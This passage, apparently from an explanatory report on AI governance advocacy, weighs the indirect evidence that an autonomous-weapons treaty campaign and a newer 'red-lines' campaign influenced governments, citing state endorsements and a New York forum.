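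The evidence of influence is stronger for the weapons campaign, though it is also indirect. In 2013 campaigners had no state willing to sponsor their cause, and by 2026 about 130 had endorsed a treaty. Four of the six governments behind the New York forum proposed formal negotiations the following month. They had wanted a treaty for years, so the forum more likely helped them coordinate than changed their minds. The red-lines campaign was only a year old when the Call appeared, and the weapons campaign also had few results after its first year.
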